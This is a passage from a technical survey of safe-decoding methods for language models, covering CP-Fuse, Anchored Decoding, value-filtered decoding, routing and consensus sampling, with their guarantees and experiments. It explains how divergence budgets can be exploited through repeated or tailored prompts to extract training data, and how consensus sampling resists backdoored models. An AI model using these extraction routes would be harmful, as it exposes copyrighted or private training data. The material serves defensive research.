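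After three copied tokens, the gap is 9.0 nats, more than the 8.6 nats that one token can close on average, so the next token comes from the non-memorising model alone. The blend copies all four tokens with probability 84 per cent under fixed weights and 0.5 per cent under CP-Fuse. Posterior weights, which reproduce a per-response mixture, do the opposite of CP-Fuse by giving more weight to the model that assigned the prefix a higher probability.

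To test CP-Fuse on code, Abad and colleagues took two non-overlapping sets of 3,000 Python tasks each. They trained a separate copy of StarCoder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, on each set for 50 passes, enough to make it memorise the solutions. They then prompted the models and blends with the start of each training example and measured the longest run of characters that exactly matched the original. The table gives the average length of the matches above the 95th percentile, roughly the worst 5% of responses.

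| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on that set | 1,470 | 1,394 |
| CP-Delta, fixed equal weights | 273 | 285 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 68 |
| Model trained only on the other set | 43 | 45 |

The last row is the standard for safety because even a model that never trained on these solutions matches short stretches of common code. Fixed weights produced matches about six times that long, even though for each text, one of the two models was safe. CP-Fuse removed most of the excess. It also solved 47 per cent of a separate set of programming problems, compared with 45 per cent for fixed weights and 42 to 43 per cent for the original models.

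Results on looser measures of similarity are mixed. On a plagiarism detector for code, which scores similarity from 0 to 1, CP-Fuse scored 0.03 and fixed weights scored at least 0.99. But on BLEU, which measures shared short sequences of words on the same scale, CP-Fuse scored 0.37 to 0.39, while the model that hadn't trained on the text scored 0.10 to 0.12. So CP-Fuse still passes on some of what the memorising model learned, in shorter pieces.

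The benefit also depends on the kind of text. On abstracts of mathematics papers, matches were 342 and 163 characters long with fixed weights, and 56 and 49 with CP-Fuse. On amateur short stories, fixed weights already did well, at 37 and 31 characters, compared with 28 and 26 for CP-Fuse. These results come from always choosing the most probable token, but random sampling gave similar results for CP-Fuse.

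Balancing protects only texts that one of the models hasn't learned. Abad and colleagues tested this by including some of the same stories in both sets. The average match for CP-Fuse was 26 characters when the sets shared no stories, 30 when they shared a tenth, 48 when they shared a third and 748 when they shared two-thirds. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. Balancing might also fail to block a dangerous recipe that both models had learned, because its text could be about equally probable under both.

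### A budget for each token

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a safe model, the anchor, with a risky one. The anchor was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The risky model is more capable but may have memorised copyrighted books. The method aims to stay as close as possible to the risky model while keeping the KL divergence from the anchor over the whole response within a budget $K$.

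Solving this over all possible responses is intractable, so Anchored Decoding gives each token its own budget $k_t$. With $\pi_0$ for the anchor and $\pi_r$ for the risky model, the decoder solves this problem at every prefix:

$$\min_p \; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_0) \le k_t$$

Adding the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_r) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_0)$. Expanding the logarithms and collecting terms turns this into $1+\lambda$ times a single KL divergence, plus a constant. The minimum is therefore a weighted geometric mean:

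$$p(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\;\pi_r(a \mid s)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

This is logit averaging with a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the anchor. If the risky model's prediction is already within the budget, $\lambda$ is 0 and the risky model supplies the token. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the weight that uses the budget exactly. For example, if the anchor gives a memorised token a probability of 0.05 and the risky model gives it 0.9999, a budget of 0.5 nats caps the blend's probability for that token at 0.38.

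The chain rule for KL divergence turns these token budgets into a guarantee for the response. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses written by the blend gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, P_0\big) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

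where $P$ and $P_0$ are the distributions over whole responses for the blend and the anchor. If each term is at most $k_t$, the whole-response divergence is at most $k_1 + \dots + k_T$.

The expectation covers the blend's own prefixes, including those the anchor would rarely produce, so the anchor doesn't have to pass a separate test at those prefixes. Moving the text towards one of them uses up part of the budget, and the guarantee compares the finished response with what the anchor would have written alone. However, the permitted risk can be much higher than the anchor's.

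An equal budget for every token is wasteful, since the two models agree closely at many prefixes. Anchored Decoding therefore carries unspent budget forward:

$$k_t = \max\Big(0,\; t\,k - \sum_{i<t} a_i - D\Big), \qquad k = K/T$$

Here $a_i$ is the divergence used at token $i$, and $D$ is a deduction that depends on the prompt. With $k = 0.5$, no deduction, and divergences of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 at the first three tokens, the fourth token has a budget of $2.0 - 0.3 = 1.7$ nats. The total divergence used never exceeds $K$ along any path, so the guarantee still holds.

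The deduction, called the prefix debt, is the average of the five largest positive log-ratios between the risky model and the anchor on the prompt's own tokens. A high value suggests the risky model has memorised the prompt. With $k = 0.5$ and a debt of 4 nats, the anchor writes the first eight tokens alone. He and colleagues introduced the debt because they found copied passages usually start early in the response.

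### Results on six model pairs

He and colleagues combined two anchors, TinyComma (1.8 billion parameters) and Comma (7 billion), with three risky models. They prompted each pair with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and averaged six measures of copying. They counted a setting as highly protective if it closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the risky model and the anchor. The table gives the best results among these settings. The first number in each cell is the percentage of factual claims in generated biographies that a search supported, and the second is an AI judge's fluency score from 1 to 5.

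| Anchor | Risky model | Anchor alone | CP-Fuse | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma | Llama 3.1 70B | 9 / 3.0 | 20 / 3.2 | 53 / 4.0 |
| Comma | Llama 3.1 70B | 16 / 4.1 | 23 / 3.8 | 52 / 4.2 |
| TinyComma | Qwen 2.5 72B | 9 / 3.0 | 18 / 3.3 | 48 / 4.3 |
| Comma | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 / 4.1 | 25 / 4.0 | 49 / 4.3 |
| TinyComma | Llama 4 Scout | 9 / 3.0 | 27 / 4.0 | 56 / 4.4 |
| Comma | Llama 4 Scout | 16 / 4.1 | 37 / 4.3 | 56 / 4.5 |

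Anchored Decoding was the most accurate and fluent method for every pair. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because CP-Fuse assumes two models of similar ability, and balancing a strong model against a weak one gives up much of the strong model's knowledge. The next best method was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words from the small model and the rest from the large one. It reached 37 to 49 per cent accuracy on five pairs and missed the protection threshold on the sixth.

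Only the first pair in the table shares a vocabulary, so for the others the method works byte by byte and sets its budget per byte. On the first pair, He and colleagues also tested simpler ways of allocating the budget. Carrying unused budget forward gave a better balance between copying and usefulness than either a fixed limit for each token or making the whole budget available at the start.

### What a budget guarantees for rare events

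These results measure how much the blends copied, not the strength of the formal guarantee, which depends heavily on how divergence is measured. Suppose a set $E$ of dangerous responses has probability $q = 0.000001$ under the anchor and $p$ under the blend, and the divergence budget is 5 nats.

If the budget limits the maximum log-ratio, every response is at most $e^5$ times as probable under the blend as under the anchor. Adding up the responses in $E$ gives

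$$p \le e^{K} q = 148 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.00015$$

If the budget limits KL divergence, single responses can exceed that ratio as long as the average stays low. To find the worst case, sort all responses into two groups, those in $E$ and those outside it. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence, so

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K$$

The largest $p$ that satisfies this is about 0.41. At that value, the first term is $0.41 \times \ln 410{,}000 = 5.30$ and the second is $0.59 \times \ln 0.59 = -0.31$, for a total of 4.99. A policy can reach this limit by multiplying the anchor's probability for each response in $E$ by the same factor of about 410,000 and scaling down the rest. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the anchor can therefore have a 41 per cent chance under a blend that stays within its budget.

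Vyas and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the log-ratio to stay close to its average in all but a fraction $\delta$ of responses. A KL budget then gives nearly the same bound as a maximum log-ratio budget, plus $\delta$. The worst case above fails this requirement because its log-ratio is either 12.9 or −0.5, and neither is close to the average of 5.

Per-token budgets add up over a response under either measure, so longer responses have weaker guarantees. The next table assumes a budget of 0.1 nats per token and the same one-in-a-million event.

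| Tokens | Total budget (nats) | Highest risk, maximum log-ratio | Highest risk, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.00015 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| 139 | 13.9 | 1 | 1 |

Both guarantees stop limiting the event's probability once the budget reaches $\ln(1/q)$, which is 13.8 nats here. He and colleagues tried token budgets from 0.1 to 20 with a limit of 200 tokens, so their total budgets for the first pair ran from 20 to 4,000, all too large to bound the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

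Carrying unused budget forward also makes the worst case easier to reach. Suppose the risky model and the anchor agree for 49 tokens, and the last token determines whether the response is dangerous. The anchor gives the dangerous token a probability of 0.000001, and the risky model is almost certain to produce it. With a fixed limit of 0.1 nats per token, the blend produces it at most 1.2 per cent of the time. With all 5 nats available for the last token, the blend can produce it 41 per cent of the time.

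The guarantee is more useful against copying because a long passage is extremely improbable under a model that was not trained on it. If the anchor gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.05, the passage's negative log-probability is 300 nats, far more than the budget of 10. A maximum log-ratio budget then limits the chance of an exact copy to less than $10^{-125}$. A KL budget limits it only to 3.4 per cent, and this figure hardly changes for longer passages because the budget and the negative log-probability both grow with length. The KL limit rises to 33 per cent with a budget of 1 nat per token, and above 3 nats per token there is no limit.

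Vyas and colleagues trained two image models that each memorised a different picture, and a third that memorised both. They sampled from the third and, as in consensus sampling, accepted or rejected finished outputs. A sample passed if its log-ratio to each of the other two models was at most 500 bits. The filter kept 96.5 per cent of samples, and none of the 2,000 images they drew from the filtered model was a copy. A limit as loose as a factor of $2^{500}$ can still rule out copies because, by their estimate, the chance of a safe model producing a particular image exactly is around $2^{-7680}$.

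Many other harms take far fewer tokens. On the bleach label, one word makes the instruction dangerous. The anchor's probability of writing that word doesn't shrink as the rest of the text gets longer, but the budget grows, so a guarantee that works against copying a page may give no protection against a single wrong word in a page of instructions.

Using the maximum log-ratio would help with short harms, provided the total budget stayed small. He and colleagues tested a version of their method that uses this measure. It balanced copying against fluency better than the KL version did, but balanced copying against factual accuracy less well. They also suggest anchoring for other safety rules, but their experiments cover only copying.

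### Repeated and tailored prompts

Near access-freeness limits each response separately, but a user can ask many times. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that a model can meet the requirement with an arbitrarily small budget and still reveal its entire training set over many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.1 bits, even under the maximum log-ratio, another model can give the correct bit of a secret text a probability of 54 per cent. One answer reveals almost nothing about that bit, but the majority of around 1,000 answers is correct about 99 per cent of the time. The user can then repeat the process for the next bit.

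The chain rule applies across responses as it does across tokens, so a hundred responses with a budget of 5 nats each can drift from the anchor by 500 nats in total. A system could count every response in a conversation against one budget, but a user could still get a new budget by opening a new conversation.

Cohen also shows that CP-Delta can copy a text in response to a single prompt that contains none of its wording. Suppose a training method stores each work under a summary of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the summary. One model then answers the summary only with the memorised text, while the other, which was not trained on the text, gives it a tiny probability. The text is the only response that both models can produce, so it has probability 1 after normalising. The same failure occurred in the example with C and D, where the only overlap was forbidden, but here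 it also affects the whole-response product. The theorem by Vyas and colleagues still holds, because the tiny overlap makes the permitted divergence huge.

Cohen's alternative compares what a user finally produces, after any number of prompts, with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work. If the user would rarely have copied the work with that model, they must also rarely copy it with the real system. This covers repeated and tailored prompts because the comparison applies to the whole interaction.

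## Choosing tokens by the predicted safety of the finished response

A divergence budget limits how far a blend can move from an anchor, but a harmless change of wording can use as much of the budget as a step towards a dangerous instruction. A decoder can instead estimate how likely the response is to finish safely after each possible next token, and favour the tokens with higher estimates. If the estimates are exact, this removes every unsafe response from the blend and leaves the relative probabilities of the safe ones unchanged.

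### Conditioning a blend on a safe finish

Let $\pi$ be any blend. Its safety value $v(s)$ is the probability that the response will finish safely if the blend writes everything after prefix $s$. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. Every other prefix has the average value of the prefixes that can follow it:

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,v(sa)$$

The correction multiplies each token's probability by the value of the prefix it would create, and then normalises. The normalising sum is $v(s)$, so

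$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,v(sa)}{v(s)}$$

As with the weights that reproduce a per-response mixture, these fractions cancel along a response, which leaves

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,v(y)}{v(x)}$$

Unsafe responses have $v(y) = 0$, so their probability becomes zero. Each safe response's original probability is divided by $v(x)$, the probability that the blend finishes safely. The result is the blend's distribution conditioned on finishing safely.

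In the equal linear blend of the tablet policies, the opening "2 tablets" has a safety value of 1/2, because half of its continuations lead to 8 tablets a day, and "1 tablet" has a value of 1. Multiplying each opening's original probability of 1/2 by its value gives 1/4 for "2 tablets" and 1/2 for "1 tablet", which normalise to 1/3 and 2/3. After "2 tablets", the continuation "4 times" has a value of 0, so the decoder always writes "2 times".

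| Instruction | Tablets a day | Linear blend | Corrected blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tablets, 2 times | 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 tablets, 4 times | 8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 tablet, 2 times | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 tablet, 4 times | 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A system that can recognise unsafe finished responses could get the same distribution by discarding them and trying again, which takes 4/3 attempts on average here. Choosing tokens by their safety value avoids the discarded attempts and lets the user read the text as it is generated. But computing the exact value requires summing over every possible continuation, so practical methods train a model to estimate it.

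### Why the blend needs its own safety value

After "2 tablets", policy A's own safety value is 1, because A would continue with "2 times", and policy B's is 0. The blend's value is 1/2, which equals the average of the two only because a single choice remains. If more tokens remained, each policy's value would cover only the case in which that policy writes all of them.

A decoder that uses the wrong value can end up with no safe token to choose. In the example with C and D, each model alone finishes safely 90 per cent of the time after C, but logit averaging always produces the forbidden token there. Weighting the openings by the individual models' values lowers the probability of C only from 10 to 9.1 per cent. The exact correction uses the blend's own value, which is 0 after C, so it never chooses C.

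A developer therefore has to estimate safety from responses that the blend writes, and repeat the work if the blending weight changes.

### Controlled decoding

An early method called FUDGE (2021) used Bayes' rule to steer text towards a desired property in this way. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the idea to any reward. They trained a prefix scorer, $\hat V$, to estimate the expected reward of the finished response if a fixed base model writes the rest. The decoder then samples tokens with probabilities proportional to

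$$\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda \hat V(sa)}$$

With a perfect scorer, this policy gives the best token-by-token compromise between expected reward and KL divergence from the base model, with $\lambda$ setting the balance, but it never removes unsafe responses completely. If safe responses earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, the blended tablet policy prescribes 8 tablets 10 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$, 3.2 per cent at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.05 per cent at $\lambda = 5$.

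Mudgal and colleagues compared two ways to train the scorer. In the FUDGE version, they sampled responses from the base model and trained the scorer to predict the finished response's reward from every prefix. In their own version, they trained each prediction to match the average of the scorer's predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only the last prediction had to match an actual reward. This version can learn from stored responses from another model, but it still needs the base model's probabilities, which for a blend would have to be the blend's.

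In tests with a small PaLM 2 model, choosing one token at a time this way barely improved a combined measure of helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing between blocks of several tokens worked much better, though not as well as generating several complete responses and keeping the best. Weak predictions may partly explain this. In 63 per cent of response pairs, the scorers gave the higher score to the response that people preferred, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model used to train them.

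A scorer also worked on a different PaLM 2 model without retraining. A predictor trained on one component might therefore rank a blend's prefixes usefully, but the exact correction also needs accurate values.

### Filtering out tokens with low safety values

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) uses a threshold instead of an exponential. Its decoder removes every token that would lower the safety value below $c$ and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. The paper applies this rule to a single base model, but the same rule works for a blend.

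With $c = 0.4$, the tablet decoder keeps both openings and removes "4 times" after "2 tablets". With $c = 0.6$, it removes the opening "2 tablets" and so also loses the safe instruction "2 tablets, 2 times". At either threshold, the decoder never produces an instruction to take 8 tablets. With exact values, any threshold above 0 blocks every unsafe response, because a complete unsafe response has value 0. A higher threshold makes the decoder intervene earlier and affect more safe responses.

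Einbinder and colleagues prove that exact filtering never makes responses less safe on average. They also limit needless interventions, which are cases where the base model would have finished safely but its response passes through a prefix with a value below $c$. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{intervention} \mid \text{safe response}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

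The proof uses the odds of an unsafe finish, $(1-v)/v$, which neither rise nor fall on average along safe responses. These odds start at $(1-p)/p$, and the filter intervenes only if they exceed $(1-c)/c$. A non-negative quantity that neither rises nor falls on average has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value, which gives the bound. For the tablet blend, $p = 3/4$, so with $c = 0.6$ the bound is 50 per cent. The true rate is 33 per cent, because the filter blocks one of the three equally likely safe instructions.

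A small neural network estimates the value from the base model's internal state at each token. To train it, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct label each finished response as safe or unsafe. The researchers agreed with its labels on 91 per cent of a balanced sample.

The proof doesn't hold for estimated values, so the researchers calibrated the threshold on a separate set of safe responses. They recorded the lowest predicted value along each response and chose the threshold so that only about a fraction $\alpha$ of these minimums fell below it. If new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, the filter disturbs at most a fraction $\alpha$ of safe responses on average, even if the predictor outputs random numbers. This guarantee doesn't limit how many unsafe responses get through.

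The table shows results, in per cent, on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for testing helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model gave harmless responses 84 per cent of the time.

| Limit on needless interventions ($\alpha$) | 5 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged harmless | 83.0 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Judged helpful | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Identical to the base model's response | 83 | 64 | 44 | 31 | 13 |

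The strictest limit on interventions did not improve safety, and reaching 93.5 per cent safety required changing more than half of the responses. The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because each figure has a standard error of 3.5 points. The judge also counted refusals of harmful requests as unhelpful, so some of the fall comes from refusals that a safety filter should produce.

Other methods, including controlled decoding, offered a similar balance between safety and helpfulness but changed every response. In a test with noise added to the predictions, filtering gave more harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings. But that test used $\lambda = 0.2$, and at that value controlled decoding can change the relative probability of two tokens by at most 22 per cent.

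The filter sometimes made a safe response unsafe. In one example, the base model declined to discuss making a petrol bomb and moved on to other topics. The filtered response opened with the same words and then began to describe a petrol bomb.

### How prediction errors affect safety

Suppose a predictor gives the finished 8-tablet instruction a value of 0.1 instead of 0, and is otherwise correct. The exact correction would then produce that instruction 3 per cent of the time, while a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would still always block it. If the predictor gives it 0.45 instead, the correction produces it 10 per cent of the time, but the filter lets it through at its original rate of 25 per cent.

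Einbinder and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for a single token. If no prediction is wrong by more than $\eta$, errors can shift at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability in controlled decoding. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is 46 per cent. The same errors can affect the filter only if some token's true value lies within $\eta$ of the threshold.

A filter still blocks every unsafe finished response if the error is always smaller than $c$. The largest error therefore matters more than the average one, and some errors in these experiments were large. Even with predictions averaged over the last quarter of each response, a cut-off of 0.5 missed 24 to 41 per cent of unsafe responses, depending on the dataset.

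The filter also needs at least one acceptable token. With exact values, one always exists once the prefix's value has reached $c$, because that value is an average of the values of its possible next tokens, which cannot all be below their average. With estimated values, every candidate may fail. The decoder samples up to 40 candidates and, if none passes, uses the one with the highest predicted value, so the threshold no longer holds at that step.

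Small errors can also accumulate. If every predicted value is within 1 per cent of the true one, the correction changes the probability of a 500-token response by a factor of at most $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reduces this error amplification with an algorithm that can backtrack to an earlier prefix. The algorithm can be exponentially faster than simpler sampling methods, but it needs a reasonably accurate predictor, and the paper leaves open when standard training will produce one.

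### Tracking a safety budget

Some harms build up over a response. Suppose that each sensitive detail adds 3 to a response's harm score and the limit is 4. Policy A always reveals one detail at the start, and policy B always reveals a different one at the end. Both policies are safe alone, but an equal linear blend reveals both details in a quarter of its responses, which gives those responses a score of 6.

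The budget-tracking method of Ji and colleagues, which extends a 2022 reinforcement-learning method by Sootla and colleagues, suits such cases. Without discounting, the budget starts at $z = d$ and each token reduces it by its cost:

$$z' = z - c(s,a)$$

After the first detail, 1 unit of the budget remains. A second detail would exceed the budget no matter which policy proposed it, so a blend with a shared budget can rule it out.

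Their theorem covers a policy that minimises expected task cost, including the infinite cost of running out of budget. If the minimum is finite, the policy stays within the budget with probability 1, since any positive chance of running out would make its expected cost infinite. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Safety costs are never negative. Otherwise, later credits could hide an earlier overrun.
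- Some policy can avoid running out of budget.
- The costs and the model's internal states meet technical conditions on boundedness and continuity.
- The decoder finds the optimal policy.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The practical version, InferenceGuard, uses a large finite penalty and searches over blocks of tokens. When costs are available only for complete responses, a trained network predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget. On a set of safety prompts with a budget of 10, the share of responses that stayed within the budget was 91 per cent for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training. A learned model assigns the costs, so a harmful response can pass if that model misses the harm.

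Tracking the budget is not enough without looking ahead. When Ji and colleagues added budget tracking to two methods that choose one token at a time, the remaining budget did not affect their choices until it ran out, and by then the methods could not recover.

### Switching between models

A system can also choose one model at a time to write the next token, which is a linear blend whose weights are always 0 or 1. In the tablet example, a router (the component that chooses the model) could avoid the overdose by always having A write the second number after "2 tablets". But if every model would continue a prefix badly, choosing among them doesn't help.

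Xiong and colleagues make this precise for rewards. They assume that at every possible prefix, at least one expert model offers a next token whose expected value is within $\Delta$ of the best achievable. A router that always picks such an expert then loses at most $T\Delta$ over $T$ tokens, by the performance difference lemma. This coverage assumption is strong because it must hold even at prefixes that never occur in training.

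They then prove that covering only good prefixes is not enough, where a good prefix is one that the optimal policy generates or that can still lead to a nearly optimal response. Even if good prefixes are covered and some sequence of expert choices is nearly optimal, a router that uses only the optimal policy's values is not guaranteed to find that sequence.

In a 20-token version of the counterexample, two experts always propose different tokens, and a token normally earns 1 point. One hidden sequence of ten expert choices lets the experts keep earning points to the end. After any other sequence, they earn almost nothing from the twelfth token on. The optimal policy can always avoid this loss by writing a token that neither expert would choose, so its values are equally high whichever sequence the router has followed. The router therefore can't tell which of the 1,024 possible sequences is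 the hidden one, and for at least one hidden sequence its expected total is only about 11 points out of 20.

The router fails here because its values are based on what the optimal policy could do next, and the optimal policy isn't one of the experts. Values based on the best continuation the experts could produce would reveal the hidden sequence.

Scoring each expert by how well it would do alone is also misleading, a criticism Xiong and colleagues make of an earlier method, Collab. Suppose one expert earns a point for each of the first 10 tokens, and a second expert earns one for each of the last 20. Alone, they would score 10 and 20, so the method chooses the second expert from the start and earns 20 points. Switching from the first expert to the second after the tenth token would earn 30.

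Their remedy, FusionRoute, uses a language model as the router. At each token, the router selects an expert and adds its own logits to the expert's, so it can raise the probability of a token that no expert would have chosen. They first trained the router to predict text and select experts, and then trained its logits to correct the experts' mistakes. Their guarantee doesn't need the coverage assumption, but it requires the combined predictions to be close to the optimal policy's, which depends on how well this training works.

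The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following, in per cent.

| | Llama-3 models (8B) | Gemma-2 models (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Collab | 50.2 | 36.0 |
| Router that only selects experts | 52.2 | 38.4 |
| One model with similar training | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |

Selecting experts beat one model with similar training only when the router's logits were added. These tests measure capability, not safety. Adding the logits has a safety drawback because it multiplies two models' probabilities, so a risk bound they share no longer applies.

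## Accepting only responses that several models agree on

Predicting whether a response will finish safely requires a predictor that can recognise harm, and anchoring requires a model that developers already trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that needs neither. It assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, but developers don't have to know which ones. Each candidate response comes from a single model, so no model continues another's text.

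### How consensus sampling works

The system makes up to $R$ attempts. In each attempt, it does the following:

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and has it write a whole response.
2. It computes the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that response.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all $k$.

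If every attempt fails, the system abstains, which means that it returns no response.

Suppose $s = 2$ and three models give a candidate response probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.0001. The mean of the two smallest is 0.00505 and the mean of all three is 0.01003, so the system accepts with probability 0.50. If the probabilities are instead 0.02, 0.000001 and 0.000001, the system accepts with probability 0.00015. The highest probability is the same in both cases, but only the first candidate is also fairly likely under a second model. The rule also rejects an excellent response that only one model would write, because it can't distinguish that case from a harmful one.

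### Why the risk stays bounded

Let $f(y)$ be the mean of the probabilities that the $k$ models assign to a response $y$, and let $g(y)$ be the mean of the $s$ smallest. In each attempt, $y$ is proposed with probability $f(y)$ and accepted with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so the attempt returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$.

Now choose any $s$ of the models. Their mean probability for $y$ is at least $g(y)$, because no group of $s$ models can have a lower mean than the $s$ smallest values. Adding this up over a forbidden set $F$ shows that one attempt returns a forbidden response with at most the mean risk of the chosen models. The tightest bound comes from choosing the $s$ safest, and there are at most $R$ attempts, so

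$$\Pr(y \in F) \le R \times \text{mean risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

The proof works for every set $F$, so the system never has to recognise a forbidden response. It also places no restriction on the other models, which an attacker could control. Suppose one of three models always responds harmfully and the other two do so once in a million responses. A per-response mixture with equal weights is harmful a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ and $R = 10$ is harmful at most once in 100,000 requests.

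When $s = k$, the two means are equal, so the system accepts the first response and the method is the per-response mixture. If developers know that every model meets the limit, they can use this mixture, which also meets the limit and never abstains. Consensus sampling is useful when some of the models may be unsafe.

The guarantee weakens if $s$ is too high. Suppose $s = 2$, but two of the three models always write the same harmful response. The system then accepts that response three times out of four. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors (harmful behaviours secretly trained into a model) than against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ models, while a single jailbreak often works on many. Setting $s = 1$ requires only one safe model, but then any one model can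 make the system abstain by giving every likely response a very low probability.

### How often the system abstains

One attempt returns some response with probability $Z = \sum_y g(y)$, so the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$.

The value of $Z$ depends on how far the safe models agree. For two models, Kalai and colleagues add up the smaller of the two probabilities over all responses:

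$$\Delta = \sum_y \min\big(p_1(y),\, p_2(y)\big)$$

This shared probability is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no response in common. It never exceeds the whole-response overlap $\Omega(x)$ with equal weights, because the smaller of two numbers is at most their geometric mean.

Suppose two of three models are safe and $s = 2$. The second-smallest of the three probabilities is then at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, because only the third model's probability can be lower than both. Therefore $g(y)$ is at least half of that smaller probability, and $Z$ is at least $\Delta/2$. If the safe models' shared probability $\Delta$ is 0.2, a system allowed $R$ attempts abstains at most $0.9^R$ of the time, which is 35 per cent for 10 attempts and 1 per cent for 44. The general bound requires a majority of the models to be safe.

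More attempts make abstention rarer, but a returned response has the same distribution, $g(y)/Z$, for any $R$. Its risk can be as high as $1/Z$ times the mean risk of the safest models. With $Z = 0.001$ and a mean risk of one in 10,000, up to 10 per cent of returned responses could be forbidden. A single attempt would still return a forbidden response at most once in 10,000 requests, because it nearly always abstains. But a user who repeats the request until the system responds could face the full 10 per cent risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always responds can guarantee a smaller worst-case factor than $1/Z$.

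The paper introduces consensus sampling through a simpler idea, the pointwise median distribution, which gives each response a probability proportional to the median of the $k$ models' probabilities. If two of three models are safe, the median lies between their two probabilities, whatever probability the third assigns. The risk is therefore at most the sum of the two safe models' risks divided by $\Delta$, the probability they share. With risks of 0.0001 each and a shared probability of 0.2, the bound is 0.001. This bound requires that a majority of the models be safe and that the safe models share some probability, while the risk bound for consensus sampling requires neither.

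### Long responses and the first experiments

The main limit is that good models may share very little probability over long responses. Even two policies that are almost indistinguishable at each token can have an overlap of only 0.0066 over 500 tokens, and their shared probability is at most that. If a third model has no responses in common with either, then $Z$ is at most 0.0033 for $s = 2$, and a system with 20 attempts abstains at least 93 per cent of the time. The two tablet policies have no response in common, so with $s = 1$ the system would always abstain, even though both are safe.

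Models agree more easily on short or tightly specified answers, such as "yes" or "no", or a chemical formula. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the models towards a common way of responding, for instance by having large models give short hints to a small trusted model that writes the response. They also describe multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. This makes abstention rarer but multiplies the risk bound by the same factor, which is 1,024 for $L = 10$.

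They motivate the method with harms that no inspection can detect, and they tested it on 30 image prompts for which one of three sources hid a number in its pictures. With $s = 2$, the system never returned a picture from that source, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same image model and so shared all their probability. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50 and 6 per cent, and the observed rates are consistent with these given so few prompts.

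In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested the method on language models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either good or harmful medical advice, combined them in groups of four, and asked each group 16 medical questions, five times each. An AI judge identified harmful answers. The system had 20 attempts per request.

| Models trained on good advice | Models trained on harmful advice | $s$ | Answers returned, of 80 | Harmful answers |
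|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

The system was almost useless when it assumed one safe model but nearly always answered when it assumed three. The set-up favoured agreement, because the three safe models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed.

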